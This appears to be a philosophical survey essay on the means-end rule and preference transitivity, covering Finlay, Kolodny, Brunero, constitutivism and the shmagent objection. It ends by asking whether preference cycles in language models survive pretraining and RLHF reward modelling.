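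Korsgaard's argument works against people who believe that reason commands Ann to close the window but can't believe in commands of reason. It doesn't show that there are any such commands. Her further claim, about norms for ends, is harder to accept. A burglar who forgets his torch has gone about things badly, and we seem able to see this without supposing that any norm directed him to burgle.

Hubin thinks Korsgaard and Quinn are looking for something that Humeans never promised. He compares them to critics of legal positivism, the view that law is entirely a human creation. A statute is valid if officials enacted it according to a more basic law, which may be valid because of another. Eventually we reach a basic rule that a society simply accepts. H. L. A. Hart argued that because this rule defines validity for the society's legal system, it makes no sense to ask whether the rule itself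 is valid, just as it made no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long.

Ultimate ends play the same part in Hubin's theory. An act is "rationally advisable" for Amelia if it is suitably related to what she values, and her values don't have to be advisable themselves. Hubin accepts that this makes rational advice less impressive than his critics want. A committed Nazi has reasons, in this sense, to do terrible things, and Hubin would urge him to ignore those reasons.

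This answers the question of where a Humean's reasons begin, but it doesn't help much with Ann. She can agree that closing the window is rationally advisable, in Hubin's sense, and still stay in her chair. In *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999), Hubin accepted that people can fail to be moved even by what they judge they have most reason to do. He thought the best a Humean can say is that reasons move people insofar as those people are rational, but a believer in categorical reasons can say that too.

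### From taking the means to having consistent preferences

If the means-end rule is a categorical norm, we might naturally expect transitivity to be one too. Korsgaard's argument about error carries over easily. Suppose that preferring one thing to another just means choosing it. The economist Amartya Sen remarked that a person can then hardly avoid maximising her own utility unless she is inconsistent. Hubin thinks this definition makes even inconsistency impossible. He describes a spa that charges a dollar each time someone enters the Jacuzzi room, the sauna or the swimming pool. Arnold pays for the Jacuzzi, then the sauna, then a swim, and then the Jacuzzi again. He has made the same round of payments as Mr. S., but nobody would call him incoherent, because he wanted to spend a little time in each room.

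So a defender of transitivity, like a defender of the means-end rule, has to say that preferences are more than choices. That makes it possible to violate the requirement, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to comply with it.

Dreier's regress would have to supply the authority of the transitivity requirement, but it doesn't extend to transitivity. Suppose Yolanda sees that her preferences among the three fruits form a cycle and isn't bothered. If we give her a desire to have transitive preferences, and she is otherwise normal, it will move her to reconsider one of them, just as a desire for strawberries moves her to buy some. Yolanda's cycle doesn't stop her new desire from moving her, whereas Ann's defect disables any desire we give her as a remedy. A Humean can therefore say that transitivity matters to Yolanda only if she wants it to or if it helps her get something else she wants, but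 he can't say the same about the means-end rule without starting the regress.

The means-end rule does not directly rule out Yolanda's preferences, although her situation looks a little like Ann's failure to pursue what she wants. When Yolanda can choose any of the three fruits, she prefers another to whichever she takes. But preferring cherries to blueberries is not the same as having cherries as an end. Someone on her way to the dentist can prefer a filling to an extraction without setting out to get a filling, since she may hope to need neither. The means-end rule applies to a person's ends, so it requires nothing of Yolanda until she adopts one. If she decides to buy the strawberries and pays for them, she has followed the rule.

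A better connection starts from the fact that people have many ends. Ann's case is simple because she wants only one relevant thing. If she also wanted to hear the birds outside, the means-end rule would require her both to close the window and to leave it open, and she would need some way of weighing warmth against birdsong. Decision theorists offer the axioms of preference as conditions on doing this well. Anyone with several ends plausibly needs some way to settle conflicts between them. But Baumann's Fred already has a way to settle conflicts between taste and price, and it produces cyclic preferences. To criticise him, we need an argument that he weighs his ends badly, and Dreier's argument about Ann doesn't provide one.

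### Replies that dispense with a command of reason

In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay denies that there is a means-end norm for Humeans to explain. He argues that a command of reason must be possible to violate, yet so plainly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He thinks every version of the means-end norm fails one condition or the other.

A norm about desires, like Dreier's, fails the second test. Suppose someone values world peace but believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be monstrous to tell her to take the means, and unreasonable to tell her to stop valuing peace. Finlay concludes that wanting something doesn't commit a person to pursuing it. If Ann merely wants a warmer room, she has done nothing wrong by being unmoved by the means.

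He therefore reformulates the norm to apply to intentions. If you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary, you should either intend the means or give up the end. This norm seems beyond challenge, but on Finlay's strict view nobody can violate it, because intending the end already includes intending what you take to be the necessary means.

His argument for this starts with a person who doesn't want to step on a kitten in the dark. She turns on the light to find it, knowing that this will also startle the fish. She doesn't intend to startle the fish, though turning on the light and startling the fish are the same action. Finlay explains this by saying that intentions involve tracking a goal. If the fish slept through this, she would make no further effort to wake them. But as long as she believes that she can't find the kitten without the light, any effort to find the kitten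 will be an effort to get the light on. So if she intends to find the kitten, she intends to turn on the light.

Familiar examples of irrationality don't persuade Finlay that someone can intend an end and be unmoved by the means. A smoker resolves never to smoke again, starting now, and lights a cigarette an hour later. Finlay cannot imagine that the smoker still intends never to smoke again as he lights it. He thinks the smoker has dropped the intention or replaced it with a plan to quit after this cigarette, though he may still wish he had quit. Korsgaard describes a woman who intends to conquer her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. Finlay says that at that moment she is no longer resolved to ride.

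Finlay is less convincing about intentions that people aren't thinking about. A man can intend all week to post a letter and walk past every postbox with his mind on something else. Finlay suggests that this is a failure of memory, or that the man doesn't strictly intend to post the letter while he isn't thinking about it. The second suggestion would mean that hardly anyone intends anything for more than a few minutes. But if the man did intend it all week, he failed to do what his end required, even though he never knowingly defied it.

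Finlay still has to explain why people say things like "if you want the room warmer, you ought to close the window". He thinks every "ought" is relative to some end. Someone watching a crime documentary who says that the murderer should have used a gun has temporarily adopted the murderer's point of view. She is not recommending murder or reporting a command of reason. Finlay uses the same account to answer Hampton, who asks what authority, outside all our desires, tells us to take the means to each of them. He replies that the desire for an end itself recommends the means, so no outside authority is needed.

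Finlay's position has a drawback, which he openly accepts. The general rule "take the means to your ends" has no authority of its own, and a particular "ought" matters to Ann only to the extent that she cares about its end. If she is as Dreier describes her, wanting the room warmer but unmoved by the means, Finlay can tell her how to warm it but not that she is being irrational.

Peter Railton, who also drew on Carroll's dialogue, offered a more conciliatory reply in the 1997 collection that contains Dreier's and Korsgaard's papers. On his account, being an agent already involves giving some weight, when deciding what to do, to the ways of achieving one's ends. This isn't a further desire, so there is no regress, and it isn't a rational requirement imposed on someone who was already an agent. If Ann gave no weight to the fact that closing the window would warm the room, we would have little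 reason to say that she had made warmth her end.

Railton can thus agree with Dreier that the means-end rule applies even to people who have no desire to follow it, and with Humeans that reason imposes no requirements. But he explains only why agents generally take the means to their ends. If Ann usually does so but fails today, his account doesn't settle whether she has broken a norm or merely behaved unusually. That depends on whether the features that make someone an agent can also bind her.

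### Whether incoherence gives anyone a reason

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Niko Kolodny raises the challenge that people may have no reason to comply with the means-end requirement, even if it is a genuine requirement of rationality and they sometimes violate it. Way, in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, draws a contrast like Foot's and asks whether rationality belongs with morality and prudence or with etiquette and freemasonry.

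One of Kolodny's arguments concerns bootstrapping, in which a person creates a reason for something merely by having an attitude towards it. An example of Finlay's shows the problem. A man decides to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, and realises that the only way he can get one is to steal it. Consider this version of the requirement:

*Narrow scope:* if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, then you ought to intend the means.

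The man intends to give her the ring, and he believes that stealing it is necessary. It follows that he ought to intend to steal it. Yesterday, before he had decided on a present, he had no reason to rob a jeweller, and nothing has changed since then except his mind. We could soften "ought" to "has some reason", and add that the reasons against theft are much weightier. But his decision would still have strengthened the case for robbing the jeweller, which is hard to believe.

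John Broome's way out is to change what the "ought" governs:

On the wide-scope reading, you ought to make it the case that, if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary for it, you intend the means.

The man can now comply with the requirement by intending to steal the ring, by giving up the goal of getting it, or by ceasing to believe that stealing is the only way. The requirement forbids a combination of attitudes but doesn't specify how to avoid it, so we can no longer infer that he ought to steal.

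Kolodny doubts that every requirement of rationality has wide scope. Suppose the man steals the ring, regrets it, and concludes that he ought to give it back, but doesn't intend to. A wide-scope requirement would forbid this combination too, but he could satisfy it by deciding that he needn't give the ring back, which looks like rationalisation. He can reason from the judgment that he ought to return the ring to an intention to return it, but he can't reason from his lack of an intention to the conclusion that keeping the ring is fine. Kolodny infers that this requirement has narrow scope. If it also gave people reasons, anyone who believed that he ought to do something would have a reason to do it, however absurd the belief.

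A defender of wide scope can answer that her requirement only rules out certain combinations of attitudes, and that if the man abandons his judgment for no good reason, he violates a different norm, about believing what the evidence supports. This seems right, but a problem remains. Kieran Setiya points out that people cannot always change their attitudes. If the first man is so fixed on the ring that he cannot give it up, and his belief about the means is too well founded to shake, he can comply with the wide-scope requirement only by intending to steal. Someone who thinks the requirement gives him a reason to comply would then have to say that he has a reason to intend to steal.

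The same man also shows why it is hard to say what reason there could be to be coherent. Coherence is generally useful, but as long as he goes on intending to give her the ring without ever intending to steal it, the jeweller is safe. If he can't give up the plan, it is better that he stay incoherent than that he form the intention to steal.

According to Kolodny's "Transparency Account," "irrational" sounds like a serious criticism because an irrational person goes against her own beliefs about her reasons. Jason Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this account fails to explain why rationality seems normative, and Kolodny published a reply in 2009. The account fits Ann no better than it fits Yolanda, because Ann may want a warmer room without having any view about her reasons.

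Benjamin Kiesewetter holds that to be rational is to respond correctly to the reasons available to you. On his view, incoherence is a sign that you have failed to do so somewhere, and we never need a separate reason to be coherent. This fits the man with the ring very well. He has overwhelming reason not to steal, and since he can't get the ring without stealing, he has overwhelming reason to drop the plan. His fault is that he keeps it. If Ann has good reason to warm the room, she has good reason to close the window, and her fault is that she doesn't respond to that reason.

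Optional ends are the difficult cases for Kiesewetter. Lee (2025), in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, describes someone who intends to visit Venice and believes that he must buy a ticket to do so, but doesn't intend to buy one. If he has equally good reasons to go and to stay at home, neither intending to go nor declining to buy a ticket goes against his reasons, yet there is something wrong with doing both. Kiesewetter could say that an intention that won't be carried out wastes attention, so if the man won't buy a ticket, he has a reason to drop his plan. But the waste may be trivial. If he never thinks about Venice again, the intention takes up none of his attention, and he seems just as incoherent as before.

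John Brunero's proposal doesn't rely on reasons. As Lee explains it, Brunero's 2020 book *Instrumental Rationality* starts from the idea that beliefs and intentions have functions, roughly as a liver has the function of filtering blood. A belief is supposed to be true, and an intention is supposed to bring about the action through the person's control. The man who isn't going to buy a ticket has a belief and an intention that can't both fulfil their functions. If he is right that he needs a ticket, he won't get to Venice, and his intention fails. If he does get there under his own control, he didn't need one, and his belief was false.

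Brunero thinks this guaranteed failure makes the man irrational but gives him no reason to change. He explains separately why people feel pressure to change when someone points out the incoherence. In his view, part of intending an end, as opposed to merely hoping for it, is feeling pressure to intend the means. This is close to Worsnip's dispositional account of incoherence, and it explains why Ann could feel such pressure without having any beliefs about her reasons.

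Lee thinks that Brunero cannot call the man irrational without justifying the charge. To call someone irrational is to criticise him, and Lee cites Kiesewetter's observation that people take this criticism personally, rather than as a report that they have fallen short of some standard, as a liver might. Someone we criticise is entitled to ask for a justification, and if we can't give one, he can dismiss the criticism. So if there were no reason to be means-end coherent, the man could dismiss the charge, and Lee thinks he clearly can't.

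Lee's own justification is that the man has broken a valid rule of reasoning. An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Intentions aren't true or false, but people either carry them out or don't. If the man needs a ticket, he cannot carry out his intention to visit Venice without carrying out an intention to buy one. Lee concludes that "I shall visit Venice; I must buy a ticket to do so; so I shall buy a ticket" is valid much as an ordinary deduction is. We are entitled to rely on such rules until someone gives us a good reason not to, and they bind us because we are rational beings.

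Lee's account improves on Brunero's in one respect. If a strike cancels every train to Venice, a sensible traveller's intention to go will fail too, and nobody would call her irrational. So we can't be criticising an attitude for failing to do its job, though Brunero can reply that only the incoherent man's failure was guaranteed by his own attitudes. But Lee's appeal to validity establishes less than he needs. A valid argument shows the man that he can't go without buying a ticket. He may respond by staying at home, and if he asks why he should either buy a ticket or give up the trip, Lee's answer is that our practice of giving and asking for reasons treats the rule as sound. Foot's etiquette enthusiasts could say something similar about replying to invitations in the third person. Lee would answer that nobody can leave the practice of giving reasons as he can leave polite society. His argument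 then depends on his claim that the rules bind us because of what we are.

Neither account extends easily to preferences. If the function of a preference is to guide a choice between two options, all three of Yolanda's preferences can fulfill it. She takes cherries when offered cherries or blueberries, and her preferences settle the other two pairs as well. One of her preferences must go unsatisfied only when she can have any of the three fruits. Lee's test gives the same result. She can act on her preferences for cherries over blueberries and for blueberries over strawberries, and still take strawberries over cherries, whereas the man cannot get to Venice without the ticket.

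## A being that is almost an agent

Lee's argument ended with the claim that rules of reasoning bind us because of what we are. Constitutivists rest their whole case on a claim of this kind. It seems to let them hold both that coherence is part of being an agent and that it binds Yolanda whether or not she cares about it. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that the strategy needs two premises, one about what agency involves and one about whether we can avoid it. Applied to coherence, the argument runs:

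1. Being an agent involves being guided by requirements of coherence.
2. We cannot avoid being agents.
3. So requirements of coherence bind us, whatever we want.

The guidance in the first premise has to allow for lapses, because otherwise the premise would amount to the strict view. Ferrero therefore says that only a systematic failure to be guided by the requirements would amount to a loss of agency. Just as a slow clock is still a clock, Yolanda can have one cycle in her preferences and still be an agent.

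If the argument works, it also answers Kolodny. Any reason we gave him for being coherent would seem to rely on a further norm, and he could then ask why he should follow that norm. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) describes the constitutivists' hope that this questioning ends with their norm, because its authority comes from the nature of agency and not from another norm.

### Two accounts of what agents need

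In her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard argues that to act is to make yourself into a unified agent. A person has many impulses, and if her body just moved in response to the strongest one, the movement would happen in her without being her action. To make it her own, she has to act on a principle that unifies her. Korsgaard thinks this takes both the means-end rule and Kant's categorical imperative, which requires a person to act only on principles that everyone could follow. She calls agency "our plight" because we keep facing choices, and choosing to do nothing is still a choice.

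Southwood starts from the first-person standpoint, which he says is made up of a person's beliefs, desires, hopes, fears, goals and values. Things can go well or badly from this standpoint because the person is invested in them. He holds that requirements of coherence are part of what it is to have such a standpoint, and that this gives them a special first-personal authority. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, reads this as constitutivism, though he finds the special authority hard to understand. Southwood's later work starts instead from the question of what to do, and Leffler accepts that it may not be constitutivist.

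### The shmagent

A chess player has to follow the rules and try to checkmate her opponent, or she isn't playing chess. But if the building is about to collapse, she should leave, and the fact that advancing her rook is the best move gives her no reason to advance it. The rules of chess matter to her only if she has a reason to play, and the rules don't determine whether she does.

Enoch (2006) argues in *Agency, shmagency* that the same is true of agency. He imagines someone who accepts everything Korsgaard says about action but is unimpressed. Perhaps this person can't count as an agent unless he aims to constitute himself, but he asks why he should be an agent. He is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without that aim.

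Constitutivists seem unable to answer him. If they appeal to the norms of agency, they assume the authority he is questioning. If they appeal to some other norm, the authority of their norms does not come from agency after all. The same objection works against any theory of what makes someone an agent, because we can always imagine someone who is indifferent to the feature it requires. If we told Yolanda that only people with consistent rankings are agents, she could say she is content to be a shmagent and buy her strawberries.

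### Leaving the game

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, whatever we do intentionally is an exercise of agency, including taking up chess and giving it up. Second, anyone who wonders whether to be an agent is looking for reasons, which is something agents do. A person contemplating suicide is still weighing reasons, and if she decides to die, she still has to take the means. So a shmagent who asks for a reason to be an agent is already taking part in the practice he claims not to care about. A being that really was indifferent might make the same sounds, but it wouldn't be asking for a reason, so the sounds wouldn't pose a challenge.

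Enoch suggests that the shmagent could stay in the game of agency but play it half-heartedly. Someone forced at gunpoint to play chess can make all the right moves without trying to win. Ferrero answers that pretending to play chess is itself intentional, so pretending to be an agent would require real agency.

This shows at most that we can't argue our way out of agency, not that we should live up to its standards. Enoch objects, in a later paper quoted in *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019), that "you inescapably do this" supports "you should do this" no better than "you actually do this" would. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen 2018) illustrates Enoch's point with a made-up game of stealing food from children. If you found that you couldn't stop playing, you still wouldn't have a reason to steal the food.

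Leffler points out in Ferrero's defence that Ferrero uses inescapability only to show that nobody can challenge agency from outside it. Constitutivists can then explain agency's authority in some other way. This defence is fair, but it means the step from the two premises to the conclusion still needs support.

Leffler reports that Evan Tiffany accepts that the shmagent's challenge is self-defeating but thinks it presupposes only minimal agency. Asking for reasons may require the ability to act for reasons without requiring a commitment to the categorical imperative. Leffler replies that this begs the question against constitutivists, who deny that such minimal agency exists. But Tiffany's point is hard to resist when the norm is transitivity. Yolanda can ask for reasons, weigh them and argue about whether to be an agent while preferring each fruit to the next. Someone who never connected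 any means with any end probably couldn't do these things. So Ferrero's argument may support a modest version of the means-end rule, but it doesn't support a ban on cycles.

### Whether agents need a reason to be agents

Silverstein thinks constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability, because people escape agency every night by falling asleep. They can't leave it intentionally without doing something, but that doesn't make it inescapable, just as he can leave his office even though he has to do something in it to get out.

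Silverstein distinguishes two questions that the shmagent might be asking. The first is whether to remain an agent. An agent can sensibly ask this, for example when she considers taking a nap or throwing herself on a grenade to save her comrades. Agency's own norm determines the answer, which may be that she should stop being an agent. Silverstein does not see this as a threat. Suppose that the aim of agency were pleasure. People who pursue pleasure too deliberately often miss it, so under that norm it might be best for them to stop deliberating for a while. The norm would apply to them again when they resumed.

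Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense if it comes from a being that isn't an agent. On his view, only something that can act on the basis of reasoning has reasons to act, so squirrels have no reasons for what they do. Saying that shmagents have reasons for "shmactions" doesn't help, just as saying that rocks perform "ractions" wouldn't give rocks reasons. According to constitutivists, to be a reason just is to be suitably related to what agency aims at. If they are right, the norm of agency doesn't need backing from any other norm.

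This ties reasons closely to the ability to act on them. Silverstein says it would be ludicrous to insist that he has a reason to wake up in the morning. But if his house were on fire, many people would say he had an excellent reason to wake up. Silverstein could answer that waking would be good for him, and that his neighbours have a reason to wake him. Someone who thinks reasons exist independently of agency won't find this convincing. Flowerree concludes in *Epistemic Schmagency?* that constitutivists can reject Enoch's question because it assumes a view of reasons they deny, but that this leads to "impasse, not triumph".

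Paakkunainen has a way past the impasse. She thinks the shmagent's question may well make sense, since a being that never acted could still be interested in philosophy and ask whether agents have a reason to be agents. But she denies that constitutivists need the answer to be yes. We can explain why an object is red by describing how its surface reflects light, without finding another red thing that makes it red. In the same way, facts about agency could explain why agents have reasons even if there is no prior reason to be an agent. Such a reason wouldn't help constitutivists anyway. If it came from agency, they would have to explain it like all the others, and if it came from somewhere else, agency would not be the source of all reasons.

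I think this disposes of the demand for a reason to be an agent.

But Paakkunainen says constitutivists must still explain why the standards of agency give people reasons when the standards of chess don't. Flowerree's example of a driver doesn't help explain this. Someone who finds herself driving, and can't think why, still ought to keep to the correct side of the road, but her reason is the oncoming traffic, not the nature of driving, and Yolanda faces no similar danger.

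### Mercurians and the Tuesday rule

Leffler's 2024 paper raises two objections to constitutivism about coherence itself. One concerns beings who have never been agents by the constitutivist's standards, and so have no agency to escape from. His example is the Mercurians, who are born fickle. They follow fashions, or want a swim one day and a walk the next, and they drop their goals for no reason. Leffler argues that nothing really matters to them, so they lack a standpoint in Southwood's sense. Yet they can be intelligent, and they can deliberate and prefer some things to others.

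Leffler thinks that norms of coherence should apply to the Mercurians too, and that Southwood can't explain why they do. Korsgaard's point about our plight doesn't help. Mercurians face one choice after another, as we do, but what a being has to live up to depends on how it is built, and they are built differently from us.

But a fickle person can still be coherent. Someone who wants to swim only today can see that she needs a towel and pack one. It also seems that something can matter to someone only briefly, as a child's enthusiasms do. Leffler therefore adds that Mercurians need not be committed to the means-end rule. They take the means to their ends often enough to survive, but only because their desires direct their attention to the means, not because they have a separate disposition to take them. Railton could reply that no separate disposition is needed, since a desire that regularly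 leads someone to the means already gives the means some weight.

Leffler's other example is harder to answer. Someone follows the means-end rule except at 2 a.m. on Tuesdays. For the rest of the week, nobody could tell him apart from an ordinary agent. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, he remembers that he has an early flight and will miss it unless he sets an alarm. He intends to catch the flight but doesn't intend to set the alarm, and he sees nothing wrong with this.

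Ferrero doubts that beings without the features that make us agents would resemble us at all. He illustrates this with a joke in which someone explains the telegraph as a very long dog, with its head in Boston and its tail in Springfield, and then says that a radio works the same way but without the dog. His doubt is reasonable for a being with no coherence, but it has little force against a man who lacks coherence for a moment each week.

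If constitutivists say that he isn't an agent, their norm doesn't bind someone who deliberates as well as almost anyone. If they say that he is, then being an agent takes only a looser rule, which he follows. They could call him a flawed agent, like the slow clock, but he follows his own rule perfectly. We judge clocks by the purpose people use them for, and constitutivists need something comparable to show that he follows our rule badly rather than his own rule well. Even if they find it, he can ask why he should care about being a good agent.

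Yolanda's position is much the same if her preferences are transitive except among three fruits. Agency may well require some coherence, but if an agent has only that much, being an agent gives her no reason to be more coherent.

Leffler's argument assumes that norms of coherence bind every sophisticated being and that near-agents belong in our practice of holding one another to norms. An example about belief makes the second assumption attractive. If someone in a political argument said that he was only entertaining his claims, and so needn't respond to evidence against them, we would still expect him to respond. But Leffler concedes that constitutivists might give up both assumptions and say only that coherence binds the vast majority of human beings. It could still bind those people whatever they wanted, but the exceptions might include the people a critic of incoherence most wants to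 reach.

### What the value of agency supports

Some philosophers defend the norms of agency by arguing that agency is valuable. Michael Bratman argues that intentions help us coordinate with other people and with our own future selves, and that planning helps us govern our lives. If this kind of agency is valuable, the norms that make it possible seem valuable too.

Leffler's second objection is that these benefits don't favour agency over close variants of it. The man with the Tuesday exception can plan, cooperate and govern his life about as well as anyone, particularly if he is usually asleep when the exception applies. In some situations a variant would be better, such as when a burglar will kill your family unless your intentions are incoherent. However many benefits constitutivists list, Leffler can always describe a threat bad enough to outweigh them.

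The threats prove less than the Tuesday rule does. Suppose you could save your family by taking a pill that scrambled your intentions for an hour. By taking it, you would be following the means-end rule, and as Silverstein argued, a norm can recommend that we put ourselves where it no longer applies without losing its authority. But someone who thinks the authority comes from the benefits of coherence can't give this reply, because here incoherence is more beneficial. They can still say that coherence usually benefits people who have plans, but that is a hypothetical norm, like the advice to avoid cyclic preferences if you expect to meet a clever trader.

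Michael Smith offers a different account of the value. He treats "agent" as a kind that sets its own standard of goodness, so that a good agent is a fully coherent one. Perhaps we can't weigh this sort of goodness against ordinary benefits. Leffler answers that someone whose coherence brought her eternal torment would not be doing well even as an agent. This isn't decisive, since a game of chess can be brilliant even in a collapsing building. But the players should still leave the building, so Smith's standard may not be enough to settle what someone should do.

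### Coherence without authority

Leffler includes Worsnip and Brunero among his targets, but his objections have much less force against someone who says only what preferences or intentions are. The dispositional constitutive view doesn't imply that coherence is valuable, so it could still be true if some variant were equally valuable. Its defenders also don't have to explain why Mercurians ought to be coherent.

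A defender of the dispositional view does have to say whether Leffler's near-agents have preferences. Leffler simply stipulates that they can prefer one thing to another, but the defender can reject this for any being with no tendency at all to repair preference cycles. The man with the Tuesday exception is easier to accommodate, since he has the disposition for nearly the whole week and it would be strange to say that his intentions vanish at two and return a moment later.

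A harder case would be a being that knowingly acts on a cycle of comparisons, as Temkin's follower does, but has no theory that could be blocking an inclination to revise them. If its comparisons explained its choices as well as our preferences explain ours, refusing to call them preferences would seem to be only a choice about how to use the word. Only an actual being could show that this combination is possible, and a trained language model might be a candidate.

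## A language model before and after fine-tuning

A language model computes how a text is likely to continue. Nobody writes preferences into it directly, so we can only judge whether it has any by looking at what produces its choices.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the result a base model, which continues text plausibly but can't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

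Suppose that some of this writing is about fruit, and that the writers fall into three equally large groups:

- cherries first, then blueberries, then strawberries
- blueberries first, then strawberries, then cherries
- strawberries first, then cherries, then blueberries

Like the choices of someone whose ranking varies from day to day, these rankings produce a cycle of two-to-one majorities: cherries over blueberries, blueberries over strawberries, and strawberries over cherries. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a share q of writers finish a sentence with "cherries" and the rest finish it with "blueberries", the average penalty is

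−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. So unless the passage gives some clue about its writer, a base model that has learned this text perfectly will give "cherries" a probability of two-thirds over "blueberries", and likewise for the other two pairs. If it always outputs the more probable fruit, it will make the same three choices as Yolanda, although none of the writers has her preferences.

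### From ratings to a reward

The next stage is fine-tuning. As Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe it, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers then make the model more disposed to produce responses that rate highly. In a common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a number r. They usually relate the numbers to the comparisons with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952:

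P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If two responses have the same reward, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. If the rewards differ by about 0.69, it predicts a two-to-one majority for the response with the higher reward, and if they differ by about 2.2, it predicts nine to one.

Suppose A, B and C are three drafts of a letter, and raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one. To match the first two majorities, A's reward must exceed B's by 0.69 and B's must exceed C's by 0.69, which makes A's reward 1.39 higher than C's. To match the third, A's reward would have to be 0.69 lower than C's. No three rewards can match all three majorities, so developers have to settle for the rewards that make the raters' verdicts as probable as possible.

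In the best fit, each draft's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If raters compared each pair 300 times, A won 200 comparisons against B and 100 against C. B and C also won 300 each. The condition for A is

σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = ⅔ + ⅓ = 1,

and the conditions for B and C have the same form. They hold together only if all three rewards are equal. The reward model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, and the cycle has disappeared.

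But the cycle disappeared because a single scale of numbers cannot represent it, not because anyone resolved the raters' disagreement. The ranking also depends on how often raters see each pair. If they compare A with B a hundred times as often as either of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last, even though most raters prefer C to A and B to C.

Some researchers have designed methods that keep such cycles. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and colleagues train a model that takes two responses at once and predicts which one raters will prefer. They then look for a way of responding that no rival would beat more than half the time. For the three letters, the solution is to produce each draft a third of the time. Gokul Swamy and colleagues (2024) also allow for intransitive feedback, using a related method in which a model competes against itself.

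### Why the model need not inherit the order

Developers next adjust the language model to produce responses with higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. For any given prompt, the ideal solution to this problem is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the probability of response y before this training, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If every response has the same reward, they are all multiplied by the same factor and the probabilities don't change. So if raters don't mind which fruit the model names, it will still choose in a circle after fine-tuning. The rewards contain no cycle, but they leave the one from pretraining in place.

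The rewards can even encourage a cycle, because the reward model scores a response to a particular prompt. "Cherries" gets one score as an answer to "cherries or blueberries?" and may get another as an answer to "strawberries or cherries?" The higher score can therefore go to cherries over blueberries, strawberries over cherries, and blueberries over strawberries. Maurice avoided a cycle in a similar way, by treating home as a different option depending on what he had turned down. A single scale of reward rules out cycles among responses to the same prompt, but not among options compared in different prompts.

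There is also a more general reason not to assume that the model ranks outcomes by reward just because developers used a reward to train it. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to assume that predicting tokens is all a model does because pretraining rewards it for that. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%, although nobody had shown the model a board.

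### Being arational and being irrational

Since a cycle can arise without any failure of learning, it is unclear whether anything is wrong with a model that has one. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) discuss the corresponding question about belief. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. Something is irrational if it falls short of norms that apply to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if the norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster.

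Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model is arational even if its internal states represent the world. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Imagining has no such standard, so there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. The function of a base model's states is to help it match its training text. If a simpler but inaccurate picture of the world predicted that text best, a state that represented the world inaccurately would be fulfilling its function. They conclude that such a state would not be a belief.

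They give a similar argument about coherence. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so a person who aims to represent it has to avoid contradictions. But a base model learns from text by people who contradict one another. If it matches that text well, its answers may contradict one another too, and requiring coherence would conflict with its task.

If raters reward truthful answers during fine-tuning, training selects the model's internal states partly because they help it answer truthfully. Hofweber and colleagues think those states can acquire truth as their standard of correctness in this way and become beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs can't both meet that standard, so a norm of consistency applies to them. They think the same could happen if developers connected a model to a camera in the right way or deliberately chose true text for pretraining, though text that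 was true by accident wouldn't be enough.

They extend this to degrees of belief. To measure one, they ask the model whether something is the case, then divide the probability that it agrees by the total probability that it either agrees or disagrees. If it would agree 45% of the time, disagree 15% and otherwise avoid the question, its degree of belief is 0.75. They then use a theorem by James Joyce to argue that these numbers should obey the laws of probability.

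Suppose, for example, that a model has a degree of belief of 0.7 that a bridge is safe and also 0.7 that it isn't. We can measure its inaccuracy by taking the distance of each number from the truth (1 for true and 0 for false), squaring the distances and adding them up. Whether or not the bridge is safe, the total is

0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58.

If the model had given each claim 0.5, its total would have been 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so it would have been more accurate whatever the truth about the bridge. Joyce proved that such an improvement exists for any degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

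Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the argument, which is that raters reward what they believe to be true, so training will favour a mistake that many raters share. They also point out that a fine-tuned model may still be under pressure to match its incoherent training text. When it contradicts itself, we can't easily tell whether it has violated a norm of coherence or done well at its original task. To separate the two, they propose experiments on models trained from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control.

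### What could play the part of truth for preference

Hofweber and colleagues leave desires and intentions for later work. To extend their argument to preferences, we would need a standard of correctness for preferences, as truth is for beliefs, that guarantees that any cycle of preferences contains a mistake.

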